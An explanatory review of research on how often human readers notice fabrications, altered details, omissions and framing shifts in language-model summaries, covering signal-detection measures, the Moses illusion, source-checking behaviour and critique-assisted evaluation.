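# Whether readers catch errors in fluent language-model summaries

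## What counts as catching an error in a summary?

People often use language models, which are programs that generate text, to summarize other text. Doctors receive drafts of their consultation notes, managers receive summaries of meetings they missed, and researchers read a paragraph instead of a forty-page paper. People often read a summary so that they can skip the source. But a summary can read smoothly and still misstate its source, and researchers have run experiments to find out how often human readers notice. The results matter most when someone acts on the summary alone, such as a supervisor who must approve an AI system's plan after seeing only a short account of it.

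Studies differ in what they treat as an error and in what they treat as catching one, so those terms need fixing first.

### An invented example

Suppose a clinic keeps this record:

> Between March and June the clinic switched 212 patients from their old blood-pressure tablet to a new one, at a starting dose of 5 mg. After eight weeks their average systolic reading had fallen by 6 points. Eleven patients fainted during the first week, nine of them aged over 75. The clinic will decide in September whether to switch its remaining patients.

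A model produces this summary:

> Between March and June, the clinic switched 212 patients to a new blood-pressure tablet at a starting dose of 10 mg. After eight weeks, average systolic readings had fallen by 6 points, and most patients preferred the new tablet. The clinic will decide in September whether to switch the rest.

The remark about what patients preferred is a fabrication, meaning a statement that the source does not support. A reader with the record has to search all of it to confirm that nothing there supports the remark. Without the record, readers have very little reason to suspect it, because reports like this one often mention patients' preferences.

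The dose is an alteration because the summary changed a detail that was in the record. A reader can catch it by comparing the summary with the record. Without the record, the reader needs to know the drug, and even a pharmacist would object only if 10 mg were an unusual starting dose.

The fainting is an omission, something in the source that the reader needed and the summary leaves out. Someone who checks each sentence of the summary against the record won't find it, because no sentence mentions it. They have to check the record against the summary instead, and decide that eleven faints were important enough to include. The summary also leaves out the word "old", but no reader needed that. Someone without the record has to know what a report on a new drug should contain and notice that the side effects are missing. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare,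 gives the same reason why omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Omissions are also common, making up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in three clinical audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

Alterations can be subtler than a wrong number. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts. The researchers changed a claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" to say that it "consistently surpasses" them, and they reversed the direction of reported effects. Human writers make such changes too. Fox and colleagues found that, in notes written by clinicians, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

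A summary is judged against its source, so even a true statement can be unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of model-written summaries with expert annotations, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is correct about water but unfaithful to the passage. *FaithBench* labels an unsupported addition "benign" when common knowledge or sound reasoning backs it, and "questionable" when people would dispute whether it is an error at all. The totals depend heavily on whether these two categories count as errors. On the collection's deliberately difficult cases, 48% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, contained a clearly unwanted error. The figure rises to 83% if benign and questionable errors are included.

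### Three ways to measure detection

Planting errors gives the experimenter the most control. Researchers change or remove something in a text they believe to be sound, then record whether readers object. Because they made the error, they know what readers should find. In 2025, Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and had planted errors in 4 of the replies, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

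Planted errors may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted, and they are hard to plant. Fox and colleagues wanted clinical notes from which one fact was certainly absent, but 32% of the facts in their clean notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a later check. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An experimenter who skips that check may fault a reader for not reporting an omission that never took place.

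The texts treated as sound may also contain errors. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard is strict, because a good short note can leave out much of what a patient said. Even so, a reader who objects to a "sound" note of this quality may be right and still be marked wrong.

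Researchers who want naturally occurring errors can instead ask experts to mark up real model output, and then compare ordinary readers' flags with the experts'. The results depend on how accurate the experts are. Bao and colleagues used eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, and gave them a tool that highlighted the relevant sentences of the source. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement could be as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.749 for the clear-cut categories. The summaries were hard ones, so agreement on everyday material is presumably better. Still, if the experts overlook an error, readers who also miss it appear more thorough than they were, and readers who flag it are recorded as raising a false alarm. The annotators also marked errors by selecting text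 in the summary, so a scheme like theirs misses omissions, which leave no text to select.

The third method is to observe what people approve, edit or act on. Researchers don't have to tell readers to look for errors, an instruction that might make them more careful than usual. But behaviour is ambiguous without a list of the errors in the text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024, and found that they used 19.4% of AI drafts overall. That rate doesn't distinguish drafts rejected for a wrong dose from drafts rejected for being long-winded. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and reports that researchers commonly measured message length and edit distance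 (how much the text changed before sending). These measures don't show whether a physician caught an error, because a physician who rewrites the greeting may still leave a wrong dose in place.

Biro and colleagues combined two of the methods by planting errors and then checking whether the physicians' edits had removed them before the reply went out. This is a better design than either method alone, but when an error was left in, the physician may have missed it or may have seen it and judged it harmless.

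### Detection, false alarms and discrimination

The detection rate is the share of real errors, or of flawed summaries, that readers flag. It is a poor measure of skill on its own, because someone who flags every summary scores 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person who sees 25 faces again in a memory test and claims to recognise each one. That person may have an excellent memory or none at all, and only a test that also includes new faces can distinguish the two. A test of summary readers likewise needs to include sound summaries, and the false-alarm rate is the share of these that a reader wrongly flags.

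Discrimination is how well a reader separates flawed texts from sound ones, given both rates. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone. Applied to summaries, the theory runs as follows. Each summary arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Flawed summaries arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since a smooth alteration may arouse none and an odd but accurate sentence may arouse plenty. The reader sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed texts and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations:

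d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell flawed summaries from sound ones.

Take an invented set of 100 summaries, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are sound, and two readers.

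| | Flawed summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 8 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 40% | 7.5% | −0.25 − (−1.44) ≈ 1.2 |
| Reader B | 16 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 80% | 75% | 0.84 − 0.67 ≈ 0.2 |

Reader B finds twice as many flawed summaries as Reader A but can barely tell them from sound ones. Of B's 76 flags, 16 are correct (21%). Random flagging would be correct about 20% of the time, because 20% of the summaries are flawed. Of A's 14 flags, 8 are correct (57%).

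That doesn't make A a safe reviewer, since A misses 12 flawed summaries and B misses only 4. If a colleague is willing to check all 76 summaries B flagged against their sources, B's list does lead to more errors. But if A lowered the threshold enough to catch 16 of the 20 flawed summaries too, the theory predicts that A would raise only about 29 false alarms, compared with B's 60.

The share of correct verdicts hides most of this. A gives the correct verdict on 82 summaries in 100, compared with 80 for someone who approves every summary without reading it.

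The contrast also appears in real data. Fox and colleagues tested language models as checkers of clinical notes, and one of their designs flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission but also 32.1% of the clean notes. By the formula above, that is a d′ of about 0.3, which is weaker performance than the 42.3% alone might suggest.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people who supervise AI. They separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is the tendency to report an error given the evidence for one. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one does not fix the other. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors'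 threshold for reporting a fault has changed but their sensitivity has not, so remedies aimed at sensitivity would fail. With summaries, better access to the source might improve readers' sensitivity, whereas a stern warning about errors might only make them flag more statements, whether correct or not.

The measure assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound texts, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test this with simple yes-or-no verdicts. Some researchers therefore prefer to ask how often a reader would pick the flawed text out of a pair, where 50% is chance. If the assumptions hold, Reader A would do so about 80% of the time and Reader B about 55%. The formula also fails at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are likely when each reader sees only a few errors. For a physician who catches 4 planted errors out of 4, the standard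 correction that Wixted describes would replace 100% with 87.5%, and an adjustment that large suggests that four errors provide little information about any one reader.

### Trust, reliance and recognising a machine's writing

Many studies ask people whether they trust an AI system, but the answers should not be read as evidence about whether those people catch its errors. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on research into explainable AI, argues for separating trust, an attitude that questionnaires can measure, from reliance, a behaviour that researchers have to observe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as a person's acceptance or rejection of a particular piece of advice, and notes that people sometimes have to rely on systems they do not much trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's shallow reasoning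 and bad mathematics but relied on it anyway, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning.

The experiment by Biro and colleagues shows why the behaviour has to be measured. According to Epocrates, a clinical reference service, 75% of the physicians considered the AI drafts safe, yet between 35% and 45% of the drafts with errors went out entirely unedited. A questionnaire alone would have produced only the first figure. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale that predicted how far people intended to rely on a system, but concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment.

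Overreliance means accepting a wrong output when the reader could have found or suspected the error. A reader who had the record open and still accepted the 10 mg dose has overrelied. Someone who sees only the clinic's summary and believes that most patients preferred the new tablet has relied on a false statement, but probably nothing on the page could have warned them.

Recognizing that a machine wrote a text is a different skill from catching errors in it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts could not identify the authorship better than chance, and only 3 of 33 guesses about fully machine-written abstracts were right. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same d′ to measure how well people detect AI teammates among human ones. A d′ near zero there means that people could not spot the machine,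 but it doesn't show whether they would have spotted a wrong dose. A manager who knows that a model wrote the clinic's summary can still approve the incorrect 10 mg dose, and a nurse who thinks a colleague wrote it can check the record and find that the dose should be 5 mg.

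## What do readers catch when they see only the summary?

A manager who has only the clinic's summary can't compare it with the source, but may still find reasons to doubt it. A pharmacist may know that treatment with the drug normally starts at 5 mg, and so question a different starting dose. Other errors are implausible even to readers who don't know the drug. If the summary claimed that average systolic readings had fallen by 60 points, most nurses would suspect a mistake. The summary might also contradict itself, for instance by giving the number of patients as 212 in one sentence and 180 in the next.

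The invented remark that most patients preferred the new tablet gives a reader none of these reasons. Nobody outside the clinic knows what its patients preferred, the preference is ordinary, and nothing else in the summary conflicts with it. Fabrications are often plausible in this way because a language model predicts what is likely to come next, so anything it adds to the source tends to be what similar documents contain. Prior knowledge is also least help to the people who most need a summary, since a manager who already knew what had happened at the clinic would hardly need one. Physicians have the same problem when they judge a clinical note without a record of the consultation, and omissions are even harder to suspect than fabrications.

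### False answers to general-knowledge questions

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) measured how people judge false model-written text when they have no source to check it against. The researchers took questions from TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models answer truthfully, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo (the September 2023 version) write three answers to each. One answer was true, and the researchers checked it by hand. The other two contained hallucinations, which are falsehoods produced by a model. A "minor" hallucination added subtle falsehoods to the true answer, and a "major" one added conspicuous falsehoods. For a question about the sun's colour as seen from space, the true answer was white, the minor version said pale violet, and the major version said a brilliant neon green that space agencies had supposedly kept secret.

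In January 2024 the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept 419 after exclusions. Each participant saw 18 answers to different questions, six of each kind, in random order. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. For 212 participants, every answer carried a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the responses might contain inaccurate information. The other 207 saw the answers without the warning.

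| | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average accuracy rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Liked (both groups) | 71% | 52% | 34% |
| Disliked (both groups) | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Shared (both groups) | 15% | 12% | 11% |

Without the warning, participants recognised 25% of minor hallucinations and 48% of major ones. Nahar and colleagues describe this as at or below chance, but chance is hard to define on a five-point scale, since someone answering at random would pick one of the two lowest ratings 40% of the time. The average ratings suggest that participants could tell the three kinds of answer apart to some extent. If we count a dislike as a flag, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and d′ is about 0.7 for minor hallucinations and 1.2 for major ones. These estimates are rough because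 people also dislike answers for reasons other than accuracy.

The warning raised recognition to 32% of minor hallucinations and 57% of major ones. It had no significant effect on ratings of true answers, so it seems to have helped people tell true answers from hallucinated ones rather than made them more suspicious of everything. The improvement was small, at 0.16 and 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Participants who saw the warning disliked hallucinated answers somewhat more often, but liked and shared them at much the same rate as everyone else.

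Participants were probably more alert than ordinary readers even without the warning. According to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers told them that a machine had written the texts and that some might contain hallucinations. The experiment therefore compared a reminder beside every answer with a general notice, and is weaker evidence about readers who get no notice. Two thirds of the answers were false, which may also have kept participants suspicious.

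The texts were answers, so the result applies only partly to summaries. Participants could often use prior knowledge, such as a rough idea of the sun's colour, which someone reading about 212 patients at an unfamiliar clinic would not have. The hallucinations also had giveaways. The minor version about the sun began with "Surprisingly", an unlikely opening for a summary of clinic records. Both differences suggest that readers would catch fewer invented details in a summary of a document they have never seen. Experts might do better than these participants on errors within their expertise, such as a wrong dose. Nahar and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to models newer than GPT-3.5.

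After the task, participants gave their reasons for judging an answer to be hallucinated. About 58% mentioned logical errors (contradiction), and a similar share mentioned a lack of common sense (implausibility). The most common reason, given by 71%, was that a claim was unverifiable. That is a poor guide for readers who see only the summary, because they can't verify the true claims either.

### Missing an error despite knowing the answer

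When people are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Similarly, prior knowledge helps readers catch errors in a summary only if they apply it.

*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis on the effect, tabulates the results of Erickson and Mattson's (1981) original experiments with those of later studies. In the first experiment, a computer displayed questions one at a time for five seconds each, and participants missed the wrong name 52.3% of the time. That figure comes from only four distorted questions. The rate fell to 26.5% when the researchers turned the questions into statements in a printed booklet and asked participants to judge them true or false. In a third experiment, with questions in a booklet, the rate was 35.8%. The researchers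 checked participants' knowledge in all three experiments, so ignorance of the Bible doesn't explain the misses.

Readers miss a wrong word only when it fits the context. According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that people check a sentence in two passes. A quick first pass flags possible mismatches, and a second pass carefully inspects only the flagged words. The first pass doesn't flag "Moses" in place of "Noah" because both are Old Testament figures who received divine commands involving water. When the name is "Nixon" instead, the first pass flags it and readers notice the error.

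Later experiments in English, French and Dutch found the same effect, with miss rates from about 9% to 44% depending on the design. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found that people missed 29% of closely related substitutes and 16% of more distant ones. In Shafto and MacKay's *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000), participants noticed 91% of unrelated names, 70% of names related in meaning, and 51% of names related in both meaning and sound.

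Barton and Sanford (1993) showed that the surrounding story affects whether people notice an error. They asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Depending on the wording, 73% to 93% spotted the problem when the crash involved a bicycle, but only 26% to 46% did when it involved a plane. People expect burials after a plane crash, so they paid less attention to the word "survivors".

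Refreshing people's knowledge helped surprisingly little. When Reder and Kusbit (1991) had participants study the relevant facts shortly before the test, they missed 31% of the distortions, compared with 35% for facts they had not studied. The task made more difference. In an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), people who only had to look for distortions caught 62% of them, while people who also had to answer the questions caught 40%. Büttner notes that part of this gap probably reflects a difference in how readily the two groups objected. Brédart and Modolo (1988) found that people missed 34% of wrong words when the sentence drew attention to something else, but only 9% when it emphasized the wrong word ("It was Moses who...").

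Most of these studies used single sentences, but Baker and Wagner (1987) used short informative paragraphs, which are closer to summaries, and asked people to underline anything false. In complex sentences, readers caught 80% of the false details in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. They missed the rest even though they knew to look for errors and the researchers checked their knowledge of the facts.

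A pharmacist who knows that treatment starts at 5 mg might therefore overlook a mistaken 10 mg, which is also a believable dose, but would probably notice 10 grams. This extrapolates from the classic experiments, which mostly swapped names and other words. Still, they give good reason not to assume that experts will notice every error they could have corrected.

### Contradictions that readers fail to notice

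Readers need no outside knowledge to spot a contradiction within a text. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested whether readers do so by giving them texts in which two adjacent sentences contradicted each other and telling them to search for contradictions. The researchers recorded an "illusion of knowing" whenever a reader missed the contradiction but rated their own comprehension as high. These illusions were more frequent when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text than at the end of a shorter one.

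The conditions made contradictions easier to catch, because the conflicting sentences were next to each other and readers had been told what to look for. A manager reading a summary has usually had no such instruction, and the conflicting statements may be several paragraphs apart. But the frequency of illusions isn't the same as a miss rate, because it excludes readers who missed the contradiction and admitted they were confused.

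Later work suggests why readers can feel that they have understood a text when they haven't. In *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) concluded from three experiments that people probably judge their comprehension by their familiarity with the subject rather than by what they have learned from the text. Their judgements improved if they first took a test that showed them how much they knew. In *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), a review of research on human performance, the National Research Council also treats the feeling of comprehension as an inference that can be wrong, and warns that people act on it as readily as on real knowledge.

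An experienced clinic manager might therefore feel especially sure of a summary about blood-pressure tablets, but that confidence would be weak evidence that the summary was right. Even a reader who found every contradiction in the summary would not catch the wrong dose that way, because the dose appears only once.

### Summaries that changed the tone of product reviews

The experiments so far used errors that researchers had introduced deliberately. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, instead studied changes that models made unprompted. They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. If the labels differed, the researchers counted the summary as having changed the framing.

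The summaries changed the framing of the source text in 26.42% of cases, averaged across six models and both kinds of text. The average for the reviews alone was about 22%. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models with between about 3 and 27 billion parameters, all far from the strongest available in 2025. The newer ones did not do better. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3, which the researchers added during peer review, changed the framing of 27% to 28% of the reviews, compared with 14.5% to 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models.

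Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on sources and summaries were independent, they could produce mismatched labels in up to 15% of pairs, which is about the rate for the three models with the fewest changes. The mistakes are probably correlated, so the real contribution should be smaller. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the first version of the paper, includes an example. A customer wrote that a tablet was fun and useful but disappointing, and that they were returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary mentioned both the good points and the return, so it seems unlikely to mislead a shopper.

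The team also tested whether changes in framing affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the university's account of the work, reports 70 participants. They read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or model summaries of those reviews. The researchers chose cases where a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Participants who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

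This is good evidence that a change in tone can alter what people say they would buy, but weak evidence about the effect of a typical summary. In the first version of the paper, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The share among neutral and negative reviews must be higher, because the 4% is out of all reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral. By contrast, *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries systematically make consumer reviews sound more positive than they are.

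Some of the effect in the purchase experiment could come from brevity, because the experiment compared altered summaries with full reviews. A group reading faithful summaries would have helped separate the effect of brevity from that of the alterations. The test of the purchase rates also seems to overstate their statistical significance. Its chi-squared value of 78 exceeds the number of participants, which is only possible if the researchers counted several decisions per person, but the standard test assumes independent observations.

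The experiment also does not give a detection rate, because participants chose products and did not report errors. But if they had noticed that the tone was misleadingly positive, their purchase rate should have stayed closer to 52%. They had little reason to suspect the tone, since a favourable review of a headset is plausible.

The study's best-known number, a 60% hallucination rate, comes from a separate test in which models judged whether descriptions of news events were true, not from these summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* misreported it as how often models hallucinated when users asked questions about the reviews. The test paired 2,801 real descriptions with negated versions, and the events all happened after the models' training data ended. In the first version of the paper, Llama-3-8B wrongly rejected 25% of the real descriptions,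 Llama-3.2-3B 65% and Phi-3-mini 91%. Those rates average 60.33%, exactly the published figure, so it appears to be the rate at which three small models rejected true news that their training could not have covered. Phi-3-mini also rejected 98% of the negated descriptions, so it called almost everything false. The 60% doesn't measure how often summaries contain fabrications or how often readers believe them.

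In the most direct test of what readers catch from a summary alone, researchers would plant errors in some summaries, keep others accurate, and ask readers who can't see the source which summaries they doubt. Neither the San Diego team nor Nahar and colleagues ran this test.

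## How much more do readers catch with the source at hand?

A manager who has the clinic's record beside its summary can catch the wrong dose without knowing the drug, and can see that the record never mentions what patients preferred. But the record helps only if the manager opens it, and even then they may miss the errors. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Some count how often people open sources, while others give people the source and count the errors they find.

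### How often people open the source

Most of the data on the first step comes from web search. Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, with links to the pages it cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. The data covered nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When a summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time and a link inside the summary 1% of the time. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result 15% of the time.

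The 1% figure is approximate. Pew Research Center matched clicks against only the first three links in each summary, which would miss some clicks, but it also counted a click as coming from the summary if the link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results.

Searches that produce a summary may also differ from those that don't, since someone with a simple question may not need to read further. A field experiment described in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, avoids this problem. In early 2026 the researchers recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension and observed them for two weeks. The extension removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. The summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no click by 34.5%. The drop in Pew's data, from 15% to 8%, is about 47%, so the summaries themselves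 probably caused much of it.

These figures don't measure checking directly. Some people click because they want to read more, and someone who only wanted a shop's opening hours has little reason to click. But even if every click in Pew's data had been an attempt to check the summary, people would have checked this way less than one time in ten.

Academic researchers have stronger reasons to check and more practice at it. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 doctoral students and postdocs use a language model (ChatGPT-4o for 11 of them) for a research task they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for 30 minutes and then answered questions. They knew the study was about how they looked for information, but not that it was about verification.

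Participants who asked for a summary of a paper they knew checked it selectively, usually when something clashed with what they remembered. Participants often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, even though readers need the source more when they don't know the paper and have little else to go on. Only four participants summarised papers, so the pattern needs confirming in a larger group. Across all the tasks, six of the 16 participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that these delayed checks may never happen.

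Distrust did not reliably lead to checking either. Nine participants said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful. One participant looked up a quotation in the original paper, found it was genuine, and then accepted the next two without checking. Six participants noticed inaccuracies but accepted them. One of them saw that the model had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that handles images, and decided the two were equivalent.

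A study of 16 people is too small to reliably estimate how often people check. As Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge, the think-aloud method also misses the quickest decisions, because someone who never considers checking has nothing to report.

In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) counted clicks in a similar setting. In September 2025, 30 social scientists and social science students searched a specialist database for papers and datasets. Each did two ten-minute searches, one with the usual list of results and one with a paragraph above the list by GPT-4o mini summarising the top five. They opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. On topics they already knew, the average was 3.86 with the summary and 5.81 without. On assigned topics, they opened slightly more results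 with the summary (3.81) than without it (3.36).

This is weak evidence about checking, because the task was to find sources and participants had to open results anyway. But the summaries probably contained errors. Before the experiment, three raters compared ten of GPT-4o mini's summaries with the titles, abstracts and keywords that the model had received, and judged five correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. Participants rated the reliability of the summaries they saw at 4.77 out of 7 on average.

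Summaries may not always reduce clicks. Schott and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues (2025) that found Google's summaries drew people's attention without changing how often they clicked. Still, the field experiment is better evidence about everyday searching because it followed over 1,000 people on their own computers.

### Reading the originals after the summary

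People who do open the source have usually read the summary first, and it may affect how they read what follows. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with product reviews. They asked 278 US residents to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. After each stage they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

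The researchers edited Amazon's own AI summaries by hand to produce one positive and one negative version for each product. They also chose either four favourable or four unfavourable reviews, so the summary and the reviews agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

Summaries influenced participants much more when they were read before the reviews. The researchers estimated that a summary moved participants' attitude towards its verdict by about 0.9 points if they read it first, but by only about 0.4 if they read the reviews first. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

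Reading the originals therefore undoes much of a first impression, but the published analysis doesn't show whether it undoes all of it. Wang and colleagues report how far each source shifted people's ratings. They don't compare the final ratings of participants who started with the summary to those the other participants gave after reading only the description and reviews. Participants also underestimated the summaries' effect on them. The summary shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%.

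The result may not carry over to factual errors. The conflicts here were between praise and condemnation, which are hard to miss, whereas a wrong dose is a single number in an otherwise accurate summary. The participants also received the reviews automatically, but a shopper has to scroll down to read them, and the click data suggest many people would stop at the summary.

### What readers find when they have the passage

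In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI gave people both a summary and its source and asked them to find flaws. To test whether language models could help people evaluate other models' output, they trained models from the GPT-3 generation to write critiques, which are short statements of what is wrong with a summary.

Each summary covered one topic, or aspect, of a text. In one example, a summary of a story's setting placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game, since the story was about "Minecraft Steve". The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Those in the experiment were about 1,500 to 3,000 words long.

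Each passage and topic had three summaries. The researchers' best model wrote one, and a labeler, someone OpenAI paid to write and evaluate text, wrote an honest one and another with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other labelers, who had not seen the passage before, then listed as many flaws as they could find in one of the summaries. Half worked unaided, and the other half also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Neither group had a time limit, unlike evaluators in later experiments who had the passage but only three minutes. The researchers asked the labelers to be thorough but to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

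| | Unaided | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries in which labelers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Unaided labelers caught the intended flaw just over a quarter of the time, although they had the passage, knew to look for flaws and could take as long as they liked. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 17% to 37%. Two features of the design probably lowered the rate. The writers had tried to hide the flaws, which models don't normally do, and the instruction to read only as much as necessary may have led some labelers to skip the relevant part of the passage.

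This 27% can't show how much the source helps, even when compared with the 25% of minor hallucinations that participants recognised without a source in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Those participants could often use general knowledge, and they only had to give an answer a low accuracy rating, whereas the labelers had to state what was wrong. Saunders and colleagues gave everyone the passage, so their experiment shows how much readers can still miss with the source available, but not how much worse they would have done without it. To measure that difference, researchers would need to give the same summaries to two groups and let only one group see the source.

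Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws across the three kinds of summary. The share of intended flaws they found rose from 27% to 45%, an increase of about two thirds, though Saunders and colleagues describe this improvement as 50% too. Labelers still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they adopted, which raises the worry that they simply accepted whatever it suggested. To test this, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every critique of their own work. The writers considered 71% of the critiques from aided labelers valid, compared with 73% from unaided ones, so the additional critiques were about as good as the rest. However, much of the gain was in minor flaws and complaints about omissions, and the increase in factual inaccuracies found was modest.

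These percentages give the share of objections that were justified. A false-alarm rate would give the share of sound summaries to which labelers objected, but the experiment had no set of summaries known to be sound. Without one, d′ cannot be calculated, and the rise from 54% to 78% is hard to interpret, because aided labelers may have found more real flaws, raised more trivial ones, or both. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques were nit-picking. There was no answer key beyond the intended flaws, and people who compared two critiques agreed on which was more helpful only about 75% of the time.

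The passages were also shorter than many documents people ask models to summarise. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes per task, and Saunders and colleagues consider the task fairly easy for people, which leaves less room for assistance to help. Longer sources might make the critiques more valuable, but they would probably also lower the rate at which readers catch errors without help.

The age of the models matters too. In 2022, the share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model that Saunders and colleagues tested to over 30% for the strongest. The stronger model probably made fewer errors, but its errors may also have been harder to see. Current models are far stronger than any of these, and the same uncertainty applies. Readers may meet fewer errors today, but we can't infer from the 27% figure that they catch a larger share of them.

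### Why comparison takes so long

To check a summary against its source, the reader has to find the passage that deals with each claim, work out whether the claim and the passage are about the same thing, and decide whether any difference matters. The clinic's three-sentence summary contains eight or nine claims, including the dates, the number of patients, the dose, the fall in blood pressure and the September decision.

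Checking a summary against a four-sentence record takes a minute or two. At two minutes a page, a 40-page record would take 80 minutes to read, while the summary would still take less than one. A physician with a long patient chart has the same difficulty. Someone who reads the entire source first can check each claim from memory, but then hardly needs the summary. One participant in the study by Schott and colleagues preferred to search without summaries because an overview that needed checking felt redundant.

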